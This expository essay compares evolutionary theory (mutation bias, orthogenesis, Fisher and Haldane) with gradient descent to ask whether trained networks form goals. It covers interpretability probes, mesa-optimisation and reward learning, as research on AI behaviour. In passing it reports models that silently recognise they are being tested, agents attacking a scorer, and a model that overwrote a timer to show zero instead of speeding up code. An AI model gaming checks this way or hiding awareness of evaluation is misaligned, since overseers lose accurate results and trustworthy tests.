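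The researchers in these studies mostly knew what they were looking for, so they could train a probe for it or recognise the relevant feature. Someone investigating an unexpected incident may not know what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that needs less guesswork. The method trains two copies of a language model. One describes the original model's activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information usually scores worse.

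Anthropic used the method when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that in some cases the model recognised it was being tested without saying so. We should keep this in mind when reading UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 rarely mentioned being tested, because that finding covers only what the model wrote. The method also helped automated investigators examine a model that had been deliberately trained to be misaligned, and they could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

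But the descriptions can mislead. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truth or clarity, and a language model can write a plausible story about almost anything. Researchers who read that a model "wants to finish the task" would still need to confirm it by intervening. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods for this reason.

Such tools are becoming more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. METR relied on the agents' extensive writing about the scorer to reach its conclusions about the Hugging Face attack, and future investigators may not have such records.

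The same update, from December 2026, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining how networks work. A full explanation has proved difficult, but translating network activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these translations, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

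Some researchers think this is too pessimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that people can already understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. This fits the evidence from emergent misalignment that what a model already represents affects what it learns from further training.

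But an investigator can identify a goal without explaining the whole network. Biologists found one feedback loop that explains how half a frog embryo restores its proportions, long before they could describe everything an embryo does. Similarly, an investigator needs to find only the states that control the behaviour in question, and may be able to do so before explaining most of the network.

### Measuring goals from behaviour alone

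Some people doubt that a goal has to be located anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has goals if treating it as though it had them reliably predicts what it does. A goal could then be a property of the whole network, with no particular state for a probe to find. People who take this view need a behavioural measure of goals. Performance, the obvious measure, doesn't separate goals from ability, because an incompetent system may fail at something it is fully directed towards.

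Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by asking how much of its ability a model uses. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

where the full-ability score is what the model would achieve if it used all its relevant skills. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Choosing at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and a model that measured the blocks as well as it can would reach 17. If it actually reaches 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring would have a lower full-ability score, so the formula does not penalise it for lack of skill.

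To estimate the full-ability score, the researchers tested each skill separately. In the tower task, each measurement of a block had a random error of about 10%, which a model could cut to about a third of that by averaging nine measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it measured each block only once and built a worse arrangement than it could have.

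Most of the eight models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. This resembles the behavior of the rats that pressed the lever less once they no longer wanted the food. But a model might also produce careless work after a discouraging prompt because careless work often follows such remarks in human writing.

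The models ranked in roughly the same order across four kinds of task, and that order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. All the tasks involved stacking blocks, though, so the property might be narrower than it looks.

The score also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model might measure too little because training gave it a competing tendency to finish quickly, and the formula would count that as a lack of goal-directedness. A high score shows that a model pursues whatever goal it is given, as the satnav does, but not necessarily that it has a drive of its own.

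*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, and its behavioural evidence is mixed. The agent coped well when researchers changed its environment without making the task harder, which suggests more than a memorised routine. But irrelevant things that looked like goals also influenced it, and an agent with a firm representation of its objective should be able to ignore these.

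None of these experiments tested for a drive in a model that had received only ordinary training. Mythos 5 would be a good candidate, given its persistence in UK AISI's tests. Researchers could look for a state that is active when the model decides to get around an obstacle, suppress that state, and see whether the attacks stop. They could then suppress the same state while the model works on a blocked spreadsheet task or a failing experiment. If the model became less persistent there too, but kept its skill at ordinary tasks, that would be strong evidence of a drive to complete tasks. If only the attacks stopped, the state would more likely belong to a habit specific to hacking challenges.

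## The mathematics of direction in evolution

Breeders can test Eimer's claim that variation occurs in a few directions, but they cannot easily observe what happens over thousands of generations when variation tends in one direction and selection favors another. Between 1918 and 1932, population geneticists studied that question mathematically and concluded that variation cannot direct evolution. Their conclusion helped end support for orthogenesis, but it was too general.

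### Why mutation came to look weak

Population geneticists first had to reconcile Mendel's discrete genes with traits such as height, which vary smoothly. Fisher (1918), in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, did so by assuming that many genes each have a small effect. Suppose 20 gene copies affect height, and each is equally likely to add a centimetre or nothing. About 18% of people will then get exactly ten extra centimetres, while only one in a million will get all 20. This distribution is close to the bell curve that real measurements follow. The theory also explained why brothers differ so much in height. Shared ancestry accounted for about 54% of the variation, and Fisher attributed most of the rest to the different sets of genes that children receive from the same parents.

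By 1930 Fisher had noticed that Mendel's theory also changed how much mutation could matter. If offspring blended their parents' characters, the variance of a trait would halve in every generation. New mutations would have to replace the lost half, so almost every individual would be a mutant, and whatever caused the mutations would strongly influence evolution. Darwin therefore had a good reason, given what he believed about heredity, to take the effects of use and disuse seriously. But because genes do not blend, chance alone would take about 1.4 million generations to halve the variance in a population of a million that breeds at random. Mutations can therefore be rare, and in fruit flies any particular mutation seldom appeared in more than one individual in 100,000.

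In *The Nature of Inheritance*, the first chapter of his 1930 book, Fisher sorted the rival theories into four groups by the proposed cause of mutations: an animal's desires, the use of its organs, its environment, or an inner urge inherited from its first ancestors. All four could hold only if the prevailing direction of mutation set the direction of evolution, so one calculation could refute them all.

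Take a population in which each individual has one copy of each gene. Mutation produces a certain variant at a rate u of 0.00001 per generation, and the variant puts its carriers at a disadvantage s of 1%. If q is the variant's share of the population, mutation adds about u(1 − q) to that share in each generation and selection removes about s·q(1 − q). The two balance when

q = u/s = 0.00001/0.01 = 0.001

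The variant therefore stays at about 0.1%, however long mutation keeps producing it. In a population of a million, ten new mutants appear in each generation, and selection removes about ten of the thousand existing carriers.

Mutation is also slow when nothing opposes it. Fisher estimated that it would need around 100,000 generations to make an important change. Under selection, a variant with a 1% advantage can rise from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations, because the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation.

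Haldane (1932) reached the same conclusion in *The Causes of Evolution* and applied it to an extreme case. Hermann Muller had used X-rays to make mutations about 150 times as frequent as normal. Haldane calculated that even at that rate, a disadvantage of one in two thousand would keep any of the new recessive types quite rare.

Haldane offered another explanation for the harmful trends that supporters of orthogenesis relied on. When members of a species compete with one another, selection can favour individuals with ever larger horns, even if the horns eventually ruin the species. This was a conjecture, and Haldane admitted that proving such cases would take statistics on survival and breeding that nobody had. But it offered a way to explain harmful trends without a cause inside the organism.

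Fisher argued that natural selection was "the sole surviving theory". The historian William Provine later counted this argument among the most important contributions of mathematics to the modern synthesis, because it appeared to rule out orthogenesis and mutationism without requiring anyone to examine fossils.

### What the calculation took for granted

Haldane's own book gave a reason for caution, because he denied that variation occurs in every direction. The Scythians lived largely on mares' milk, yet nobody had bred a mare that gave milk like a dairy cow, and Haldane thought this was because mares had not varied in that way. Horses occasionally grow horns, so he thought a breeder could probably produce a horned horse, but he doubted that one could produce a feathered one. He concluded that evolution "can only follow certain paths". He was mainly concerned with which variations were available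 at all, and did not work out what happens when two useful variations are both possible and one arises more often.

Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001) worked this out in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*. The older calculation compares the effects of mutation and selection in a population that already contains both versions of a gene. But a population may have to wait for a useful mutation, and the first one to arise and survive may then determine which way the population evolves.

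Most new mutants die out, including useful ones. A bacterium with a 1% advantage leaves slightly more descendants than its neighbours on average, but it can easily leave none. Haldane showed in 1927 that if a mutant has a small advantage s, the probability that its descendants eventually take over is about 2s, or 2% for this bacterium. Suppose two useful mutations, A and B, are possible in a population of 1,000.

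| | Mutation A | Mutation B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation rate | 4 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Advantage | 1% | 2% |
| Average wait for a new mutant | 250 generations | 1,000 generations |
| Chance that its descendants take over | about 2% | about 4% |
| Average wait for a mutant that succeeds | 12,500 generations | 25,000 generations |

Although B is twice as beneficial, A is twice as likely to get there first. In general, the odds of path 1 over path 2 are about

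(u₁·s₁)/(u₂·s₂)

where each u is a mutation rate and each s an advantage. In this case the odds are 4 × ½, or two to one. Population geneticists call this an *origin-fixation* model, because a mutation must first originate and then become fixed, which means that it spreads to the whole population.

Selection favours both A and B over the existing type, so mutation can bias the outcome without overpowering selection. Stronger selection does not remove the bias, because the odds stay the same if both advantages double. Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, simulated such populations and found that varying the strength of selection 200-fold made no difference to how far mutation bias affected the outcome. Making mutations rarer brought the results closer to the formula, whereas Fisher's reasoning implies that rarer mutations should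 matter less.

The effect disappears if the population already contains both variants, and in that case Fisher and Haldane's argument is correct. When each variant began at 0.5%, the fitter one nearly always won, even when mutation favoured the other a thousandfold. Stoltzfus compares this case to a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, where a customer who prefers cherry takes cherry. He compares the case where variants must first arise by mutation to sushi passing on a conveyor. If five plates of salmon pass for every one of tuna, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat mostly salmon.

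How long the bias matters also depends on how the first mutation affects the value of the second. If A and B are useful independently, the population will eventually acquire both, and the bias affects only the order. If A makes B useless, the bias may permanently decide the outcome. Stoltzfus had earlier simulated a gene that mutated more often towards the DNA letters G and C, and in which only beneficial changes were kept. When there was a single best sequence, the gene still reached it, but by a different route. When there were many locally good sequences, the composition of its protein shifted steadily in the direction of the bias, so a mutation bias that persists can produce a long-term trend.

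### Experiments that change the bias

The most direct test is to change the mutations that arise while leaving selection alone. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments of this kind. In one, Alejandro Couce's team exposed 192 lines of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to rising doses of an antibiotic. Some lines had one of two DNA repair defects, each of which makes different types of mutation more common. These lines tended to become resistant through the type of mutation that their defect makes common. The defects also raise the overall mutation rate, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of mutation type.

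Horton and colleagues changed much less. They studied two strains of a soil bacterium that had lost the ability to move. One strain adapted through the same single-letter change more than 95% of the time, while the other used changes in various genes. The difference came from a mutational hotspot, which depended on a few DNA letters that had no effect on the protein. The first strain stopped relying on that change when the researchers removed the hotspot, and the second began relying on it when they built the hotspot in. Since the protein stayed the same, it is hard to see what other than the mutation rate could explain this.

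Ordinary mutation biases can also be large. In another bacterium, Craig MacLean's team measured the rates of 11 mutations that give resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin, and the rates differed 30-fold. The resistant variants' chances of spreading differed only about twofold. The two mutations that evolved most often had only middling fitness.

The effect looks smaller outside the laboratory. Stoltzfus and David McCandlish collected 231 natural cases in which separate lineages had adapted through the same change. Most organisms produce *transitions*, mutations that swap chemically similar DNA letters, more readily than *transversions*, which swap dissimilar ones. Transitions were two to three times as common among these adaptations as they would be without that bias, compared with four to seven times in laboratory cases.

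Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, tested whether a long-standing mutation bias uses up the beneficial mutations of the kind it favours. About 54% of single-letter mutations in normal *E. coli* are transitions, where equal rates would give 33%. The researchers deleted repair genes to make strains that ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. They isolated about 100 single mutations from each strain and measured how well the bacteria grew. The strains that reversed the ancestral bias had the highest proportion of beneficial mutations, and those that exaggerated it had a proportion up to ten times lower, probably because most of the useful transitions had already occurred in the bacteria's ancestors.

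*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) treats this result as direct support for the idea that a shift in mutation bias can redirect adaptation. That goes a little further than the experiment did, because Sane and colleagues measured mutations one at a time and did not let the strains adapt. Most of the altered strains had also picked up other mutations. Sane and colleagues show how much the supply of useful mutations can change, but the experiments by Couce and Horton are better evidence of redirection.

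### Biases that come from development

Variation can also be uneven even when every DNA letter mutates at the same rate, because several genetic changes may lead to the same result in the body. For example, cells read DNA three letters at a time, and GAT specifies the amino acid aspartate. Two single-letter changes, to GAA and GAG, replace aspartate with glutamate, but only one, to GTT, replaces it with valine. Glutamate will therefore arise twice as often as valine. In the formula, a twofold bias has the same effect whether it comes from chemistry or from development.

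Bodies may have a more general bias towards simple forms. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested a formula for the probability that one random mutation turns form x into form y:

P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−aK − b)

K is the amount of extra information needed to describe y once x is known, and a and b are constants. If a is 1 and b is 0, a form that takes three extra bits to describe has a probability of at most one in eight, and a form that takes ten has a probability of at most about one in a thousand. A mutation is therefore much more likely to repeat or delete an existing part than to produce an intricate new one.

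The researchers tried this on computer models, including ones of a daily biological clock, gene networks and the growth of ringed seals' teeth. The bias appeared in every model except perhaps one of folded proteins, although the formula seldom passed all three of their accuracy tests. The formula sets only an upper limit on how common a form can be, so a simple form can still be rare. The researchers did not simulate populations, so their results concern the supply of variation and not how evolution acts on it. If this bias does steer evolution, it steers it towards simplicity, roughly the reverse of what Nägeli expected from his perfecting principle.

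### How much of evolution this affects

The main dispute is about how often natural populations have to wait for new mutations. Cano and colleagues report simulations in which this depends on population size multiplied by mutation rate. Mutation bias had its full effect when that product was about 0.0001, and lost most of its effect as the product rose from 0.01 to 1. If the relevant mutations have a combined rate of one in ten million, the product is 0.0001 for a population of 1,000 and 1 for a population of ten million.

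The influence of mutation bias clearly depends on population size, but the simulations contradict the view of some biologists that it also requires weak selection. It depends on the kind of trait as well. Castle's hooded rats already had plenty of variation in their coats, and the same is probably true of body size and horn length. Most of the good evidence for mutation bias concerns single DNA letters in microbes. Nobody has shown that such a bias gave the titanotheres their horns, so these results do not vindicate Osborn, and they support only part of what Eimer said. Stoltzfus and a few collaborators have written much of the theory and helped write the review by Cano and colleagues, though several other laboratories did the experiments.

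### How the eclipse ended

The rival theories failed for different reasons. Evidence refuted some claims, such as that rats inherit their parents' training and that horses evolved in a single line. Fisher and Haldane also refuted the strong version of orthogenesis, in which a tendency to vary in a harmful direction overcomes steady selection against it. The mutation rates that biologists have measured are too low for this to happen.

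Biologists stopped needing the life force and entelechy once selection and ordinary chemistry explained the same facts. Nobody refuted either idea, and probably nobody could have. Much of Simpson's case against inner trends was similar. He argued in 1944 that selection within populations could produce the trends in the fossil record. That removed the need for a special cause without proving that selection had produced every trend.

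The more modest claim, that organisms vary more readily in some directions and that this affects where evolution goes, deserved better treatment. Whitman had claimed little more than that the range of variation is limited, and Haldane partly agreed. But the idea lost credit together with orthogenesis, partly, it seems, because its supporters had low standing. *The Unfinished Synthesis* (Sepkoski, 2018) describes palaeontology before the 1940s as a second-class discipline in the eyes of many Darwinians. Morgan told palaeontologists in 1916 that they could never know whether a difference between fossils came from one genetic change or a thousand. He was right, and fossils alone could not have settled the question. But that was a reason to look for the bias in breeding experiments, not to assume that it had no effect.

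Even Simpson may have had to give up some of his views. In his 1944 book, he proposed that small, isolated populations sometimes evolve in rapid bursts, and he denied that all evolution is adaptive. He dropped the bursts almost entirely from the 1953 revision. Stephen Jay Gould took this as a sign that the modern synthesis had "hardened" into a doctrine about adaptation. Other historians have criticised that account, and Sepkoski declines to judge between them.

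Evolutionary developmental biologists, who study how changes in development produce changes in form, reopened the question in the 1980s. John Maynard Smith and colleagues wrote in 1985 that the doctrine that mutation is a weak force in evolution "deserves reexamination", but as Stoltzfus points out, they did not explain how a bias in variation could have a lasting effect when selection opposed it. Critics complained about the missing mechanism for years. Yampolsky and Stoltzfus supplied one in 2001, using simple mathematics that Fisher could easily have done.

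### The opposite excess

In 1893 Weismann published an essay on the "all-sufficiency" of natural selection. He argued that biologists had to accept selection as the explanation of adaptation even where they could not show it at work, because every other explanation required a principle of design. Within three years he had weakened this position. He could not see how selection would keep shrinking an organ that was already useless, so he proposed a limited form of directed variation, in which one chance reduction in the hereditary material leads to more.

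Fisher rejected the momentum as unnecessary and was sensibly cautious about the examples. Worker ants, for instance, have lost the pouch in which a queen stores sperm, and Fisher said nobody knew enough to decide whether losing it had helped the colony. But he also wrote that if selection seemed unable to explain a fact, biologists should for the time being accept the fact as inexplicable, which makes the theory of selection as impossible to refute as entelechy was.

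Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked this habit in 1979, in a paper named after the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces left over where a dome rests on rounded arches. The mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of a similar mistake, saying that they divided an organism into traits, invented a benefit for each one, and invented another when a benefit turned out to be wrong. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider by-products, chance and the limits of development as well.

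Mayr replied in 1983 that biologists should still try selection first, because they can test a proposed benefit but can hardly prove that a trait arose by chance. This is a reasonable place to start, and Gould himself had found a use for the Irish elk's antlers where others saw only a burden. But the advice causes trouble if nobody says when to stop looking for a benefit, and alternatives to selection can be more specific than "chance".

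*Constructive neutral evolution* (Stoltzfus, 2012) describes a trend towards complexity that needs no benefit. Certain single-celled organisms keep a storage copy of their genes in separate pieces and reassemble the pieces to make a working copy. Because the cell can put the pieces back in order, mutations that rearrange the stored copy do little harm. A gene in six pieces has 23,040 possible arrangements and only one is in order, so random changes tend to scramble it further. Once the genes are scrambled, the cell needs its ability to reassemble them, and selection preserves that ability as a function. No one knows how much of life's complexity arose this way.

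### Direction without purpose

A 2026 review, *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance*, distinguishes two meanings of "random" that biologists often confuse. Mutations are random in that they occur whether or not they would help the organism, as Luria and Delbrück demonstrated, but not in the sense of being equally frequent. Supporters of orthogenesis noticed something like this unevenness, and some, such as Cope, inferred an aim from it. Their opponents rightly rejected the aim but also treated the unevenness as unimportant.

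Experiments can distinguish variation that is merely biased from variation that serves a purpose. If biased variation gives a lineage its direction, then changing the bias while selection stays the same should change the direction, as it did in Horton's bacteria. If the variation serves a purpose, it should change when the organism's needs change. An experimenter could make the most common mutation harmful and check whether it still arises at the same rate, as it should if the bias has no purpose. Both tests could also apply to inductive bias in neural networks.

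Ignoring the bias also leads to measurable errors. Anyone who had ranked MacLean's resistance mutations by fitness alone would have wrongly predicted which ones would prevail.

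## What the mathematics of gradient descent says about goals

Mutations arise whether or not they would help the organism. In gradient descent, the training program calculates every change so that it will help, at least with the examples at hand. Some of the arguments that refuted directed variation in biology may therefore fail for networks. To see which ones, we need the rule that the program follows:

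w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of weights, L is the loss on the current batch of examples, and ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each weight. The *learning rate*, η, is a small number that scales the step. In the earlier network with a single weight of 2, the slope was −36, so a learning rate of 0.01 raised the weight to 2.36.

The update rule in gradient descent contains no term for a goal. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) tells students that training a network is conceptually no different from fitting a line to points on a graph. That is a fair description of the procedure, but it does not settle what the fitted network does.

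### Gradient descent and selection, part by part

| | Natural selection | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Many organisms | One network | One network making many attempts |
| Variation | Mutation and the mixing of genes, regardless of need | A change calculated from the slopes | Attempts that differ partly by chance |
| Inheritance | Offspring receive genes and grow a new body | Each step starts from the current weights | Each step starts from the current weights |
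| Credit for success | Goes to the whole organism | Goes to each weight according to its slope | Starts as one score for a whole attempt |

Inheritance is more direct in a network than in an animal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, while training sets the network's weights themselves.

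Gradient descent also assigns credit more precisely than natural selection does, at least in pretraining. Selection acts on the whole animal, so a slightly harmful gene can spread because it lies next to a useful one on the same chromosome. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for every weight. Reinforcement learning is less precise, because a useless step in a successful attempt gets credit along with the useful ones. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, but if the useless step nearly always accompanies success, training will keep strengthening it as a by-product.

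People dispute whether all this still counts as selection. The essay *Optimisation* classes gradient descent as a selective process and warns that people tend to see intentions in the products of such processes. One reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no competition and nothing to accept or reject. Another replied that it chooses among all the small steps it could take. That reply seems strained, since the program calculates one step and never tries the others.

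### When the two procedures are equivalent

Random mutation can approximate gradient descent. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a procedure that never calculates a gradient. It changes all the weights of one network at random and keeps the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows. They proved that when the mutations are very small, the procedure is equivalent on average to gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β measures how strictly the procedure rejects mutations that raise the loss.

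Suppose that a mutation moves one weight up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, that moving it up is harmful, and that the procedure keeps every downward change but only 90% of the upward ones. On average the weight moves down by 0.005 − 0.9 × 0.005, or 0.0005, per mutation. If the slope were twice as steep, the procedure would keep only about 81% of the upward changes, and the weight would move down by 0.00095, nearly twice as fast. The average movement therefore follows the slope even though each mutation is random, and this doesn't require a population. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) likewise describes a class of evolutionary algorithms that is formally equivalent to gradient descent in certain settings.

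Oly Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, worked out the conditions under which natural selection would behave this way. Fitness must depend on the genome in a fixed way. The genome must be a fixed-length list of continuously adjustable numbers. Mutations must be tiny and equally likely in every direction. Finally, the population must consist of one parent and its two offspring, one of them a mutant, with no exchange of genes. Sourbut could replace the conditions on population and gene exchange by assuming a larger population in which genes eventually mix completely, which rules out the formation of new species.

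Sourbut acknowledged that none of the conditions fully holds in nature. Fitness depends on other organisms that are also evolving, and DNA comes in discrete letters. The mutation biases that steer bacteria down one path over another also violate the condition about direction.

A critic objected that in real training, the randomness comes from the choice of examples in each batch. Suppose the slopes for two weights average to zero over the whole dataset but are equal to each other on every single example. Each batch will then push both weights up or both down, whereas random mutations would move them independently. The critic also thought the result was nearly inevitable, because if the slope is the only thing that distinguishes one direction from another, any procedure that tests tiny random changes has to follow it on average.

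Sourbut replied that a more realistic model of selection would also produce correlated changes, and that such details hardly affect the general conclusion that a process can select for an outcome without producing anything that wants it. That conclusion is right, but the CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin, show it more directly. The equivalence is much weaker support for specific predictions about what a network will learn, because those predictions depend on the details the equivalence leaves out.

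Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, instead defines selection broadly enough to cover both cases. A system undergoes *cumulative selection* if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state tends to last about as long as the recent ones did. Arthur thinks a network qualifies because random batches vary the weights, weights near an optimum change little, and a small learning rate keeps each state close to the one before.

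Arthur recognises the objection that the gradient biases the variation, and compares this to selective breeding. But a breeder such as Castle chooses which rats become parents and cannot specify the next mutation, whereas the training program specifies the change itself. This difference matters little to the rest of Arthur's theory, since he includes networks mostly to stimulate ideas, but it is the most important one for the question of goals.

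### Changes that answer a need

Variation serves a need if it changes when the need changes. Unlike bacterial mutation, gradient descent passes this test. In the one-weight network, the correct answer was 12 and the first step raised the weight from 2 to 2.36. If an engineer changes the correct answer to 0, the slope becomes +36 and the first step lowers the weight to 1.64.

The refutation of directed variation does not apply to pretraining. Fisher showed that mutation is too weak to move a population against selection, but his argument assumes that the two are separate and can oppose each other. In pretraining, variation and selection are a single calculation. Something close to the neo-Lamarckians' theory, which was wrong about rats, is therefore true of networks, since the changes respond to a deficiency and the next version inherits them.

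Still, the only need this step meets is lower loss on the present batch. If the next batch contains examples that call for a smaller weight, the step to 2.36 will have made the network worse at them, and the program will correct this only when it calculates the next slopes. So training pushes a network towards lower error, but the claim that it pushes the network towards honesty, reward or power requires a further argument about how the network achieves that lower error.

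### Two features that always occur together

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. If the agent later meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door, it might go to either.

A model with two weights can show what decides such cases. Suppose it scores objects using two inputs. The first is 1 if the object is a door, and the second is 3 if the object is red, perhaps because the camera registers colour strongly. Each input is otherwise 0. The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. It is trained on one example, a red door, with inputs (1, 3) and a correct score of 1.

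Every pair of weights for which w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 has a loss of exactly zero. With one such pair, (1, 0), the model responds only to doors, and with another, (0, ⅓), only to red.

Both weights start at zero, and the loss is the square of the error. The slopes are −2 and −6, because changing the second weight has three times the effect on the score. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step gives weights of (0.1, 0.3) and a score of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. A smaller learning rate would take more steps along the same line and approach the same point.

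When the features appear separately, a blue door scores 0.1 and a red object that is not a door scores 0.9, so the model responds mostly to red. The training data cannot explain this, because a model that ignored colour would have fit them equally well. The scale of the inputs explains part of it. If redness had registered as 1 instead of 3, the weights would have ended at (0.5, 0.5), and the two features would have counted equally.

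The starting weights explain the rest. If training uses the original inputs but starts from weights of (0.6, 0), it ends at (0.64, 0.12). A blue door then scores 0.64 and a red object 0.36, so the preference has reversed.

When several solutions fit the training data, inductive bias determines which one is learned, and more varied data leave fewer solutions that fit. If training also includes a blue door with a correct score of 1, only the weights (1, 0) fit both examples, and gradient descent will reach them from any starting point if it runs long enough with a small learning rate. Similarly, moving the coin in a few levels made the agents far more likely to go for it.

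The two-weight model has no goal, as it only scores objects, and unlike a large network it doesn't learn its own features. In a large network, the counterpart of scale is probably how strongly earlier training has made the network represent a feature, which would fit the finding that fine-tuning reuses functions acquired in pretraining. The two-weight model is still a useful test of more ambitious arguments. An argument about goals is flawed if it would also predict what this model learns without mentioning scale or starting point.

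### Networks that learn to search

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what training optimises a network for, which is close to the network's function, from what the network itself optimises for, if anything. By their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans and scores them against an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained network that does this a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective may differ from the loss or reward used to train it.

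They offer a simple model of when training would produce such a network. Training can supply a total amount P of optimisation, and the network must cope with N situations that each require different behaviour. The network could also do an amount x of optimisation for itself in each situation, but building that ability costs f(x). The total available in each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training has P = 1,000 units of effort, and building a search ability worth x in every situation takes f(x) = 10x units. With five situations, training that builds only fixed habits can put 200 units into each. If it puts half its effort into a search ability worth 50, each situation gets 100 from habits and 50 from search, for a lower total of 150. With 100 situations, fixed habits alone provide only 10 each, while the same split provides 5 + 50, or 55. Search is therefore a better use of effort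 when situations are more varied.

Their second reason is that search can be a compact solution. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a short program that can find a path through any maze. If training favours simple networks, it might produce the search program even when the network is trained on only one maze.

One reason to doubt that gradient descent will produce a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself runs a search, is that it has to get there by small steps. Half of a search procedure may be useless, and then gradient descent would have no slope to follow towards the other half. A limit on computing time would also favour heuristics over search.

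The formula assumes that every situation needs entirely different behaviour. If many situations are similar, the same habits will work in many of them, and search loses some of its advantage. But the central prediction has held up reasonably well. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than existed then. The Sokoban network later turned out to plan its moves, although nobody had built planning into it.

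This argument's main point is that the training signal and the network's goal can differ. It also accounts for inductive bias, both as a preference for simplicity and as the difficulty of reaching a solution by small steps. However, it is much more informative about whether a network will search than about what it will search for, and a network could have a goal without searching. Hubinger and colleagues admit that they do not know whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for pursuing a coherent objective.

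### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Textbooks often describe the agent as trying to maximise its reward, but in 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that this confuses what reward does with what the agent wants. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot may work out that the button controls its training, but it has no reason yet to want the button pressed.

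Turner also answered the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. If the robot gets its reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, training selects equally for agents that want rubbish in bins. If all the bins are green, it selects equally for agents that want to put things in green containers. The selection argument applies equally to each of these goals, so it gives no reason to expect agents to want reward in particular.

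The mathematics supports Turner here, and it also shows where the argument could fail. In a very simple form of reinforcement learning, the agent has one adjustable number for each kind of attempt, and raising the number makes that kind more frequent. On average, an update changes the number in proportion to

p(r − r̄)

where p is how often the agent makes that kind of attempt, r is the reward it brings, and r̄ is the average reward over all attempts. Population geneticists use almost the same formula for how a variant's share changes under selection.

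Suppose the agent just works on the task in 99% of attempts and earns an average of 0.5. In the other 1%, it reasons about what the grader will check and earns 0.9. The overall average is 0.504, so the push towards reasoning about the grader is 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.504), or about 0.004. This is small but positive, and at first it grows as such attempts become more common. The push would be zero if reasoning about the grader earned only the average, or if the agent never did it, however much reward it could have earned.

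Turner's original argument relied on this last case. An agent trained from scratch knows nothing about reward at the start, so it forms other motives first. In 2025 Turner withdrew this part of the argument, because a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks models are more likely to pursue reward directly than Turner thought in 2022, but still does not expect reward to become their main aim.

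Critics dispute how much of the original claim still holds, and some say it applies only to older kinds of agent. Turner distinguishes seeking the reward signal itself from finding an unintended way to satisfy a task, such as writing answers to known tests into a program. Nearly everything called reward hacking is of the second kind. One critic replied with the case of a model that was told to make a program faster and instead overwrote the timer to show zero. It is hard to say whether the timer is part of the task or part of the reward, so the distinction may be less clear than Turner suggests.

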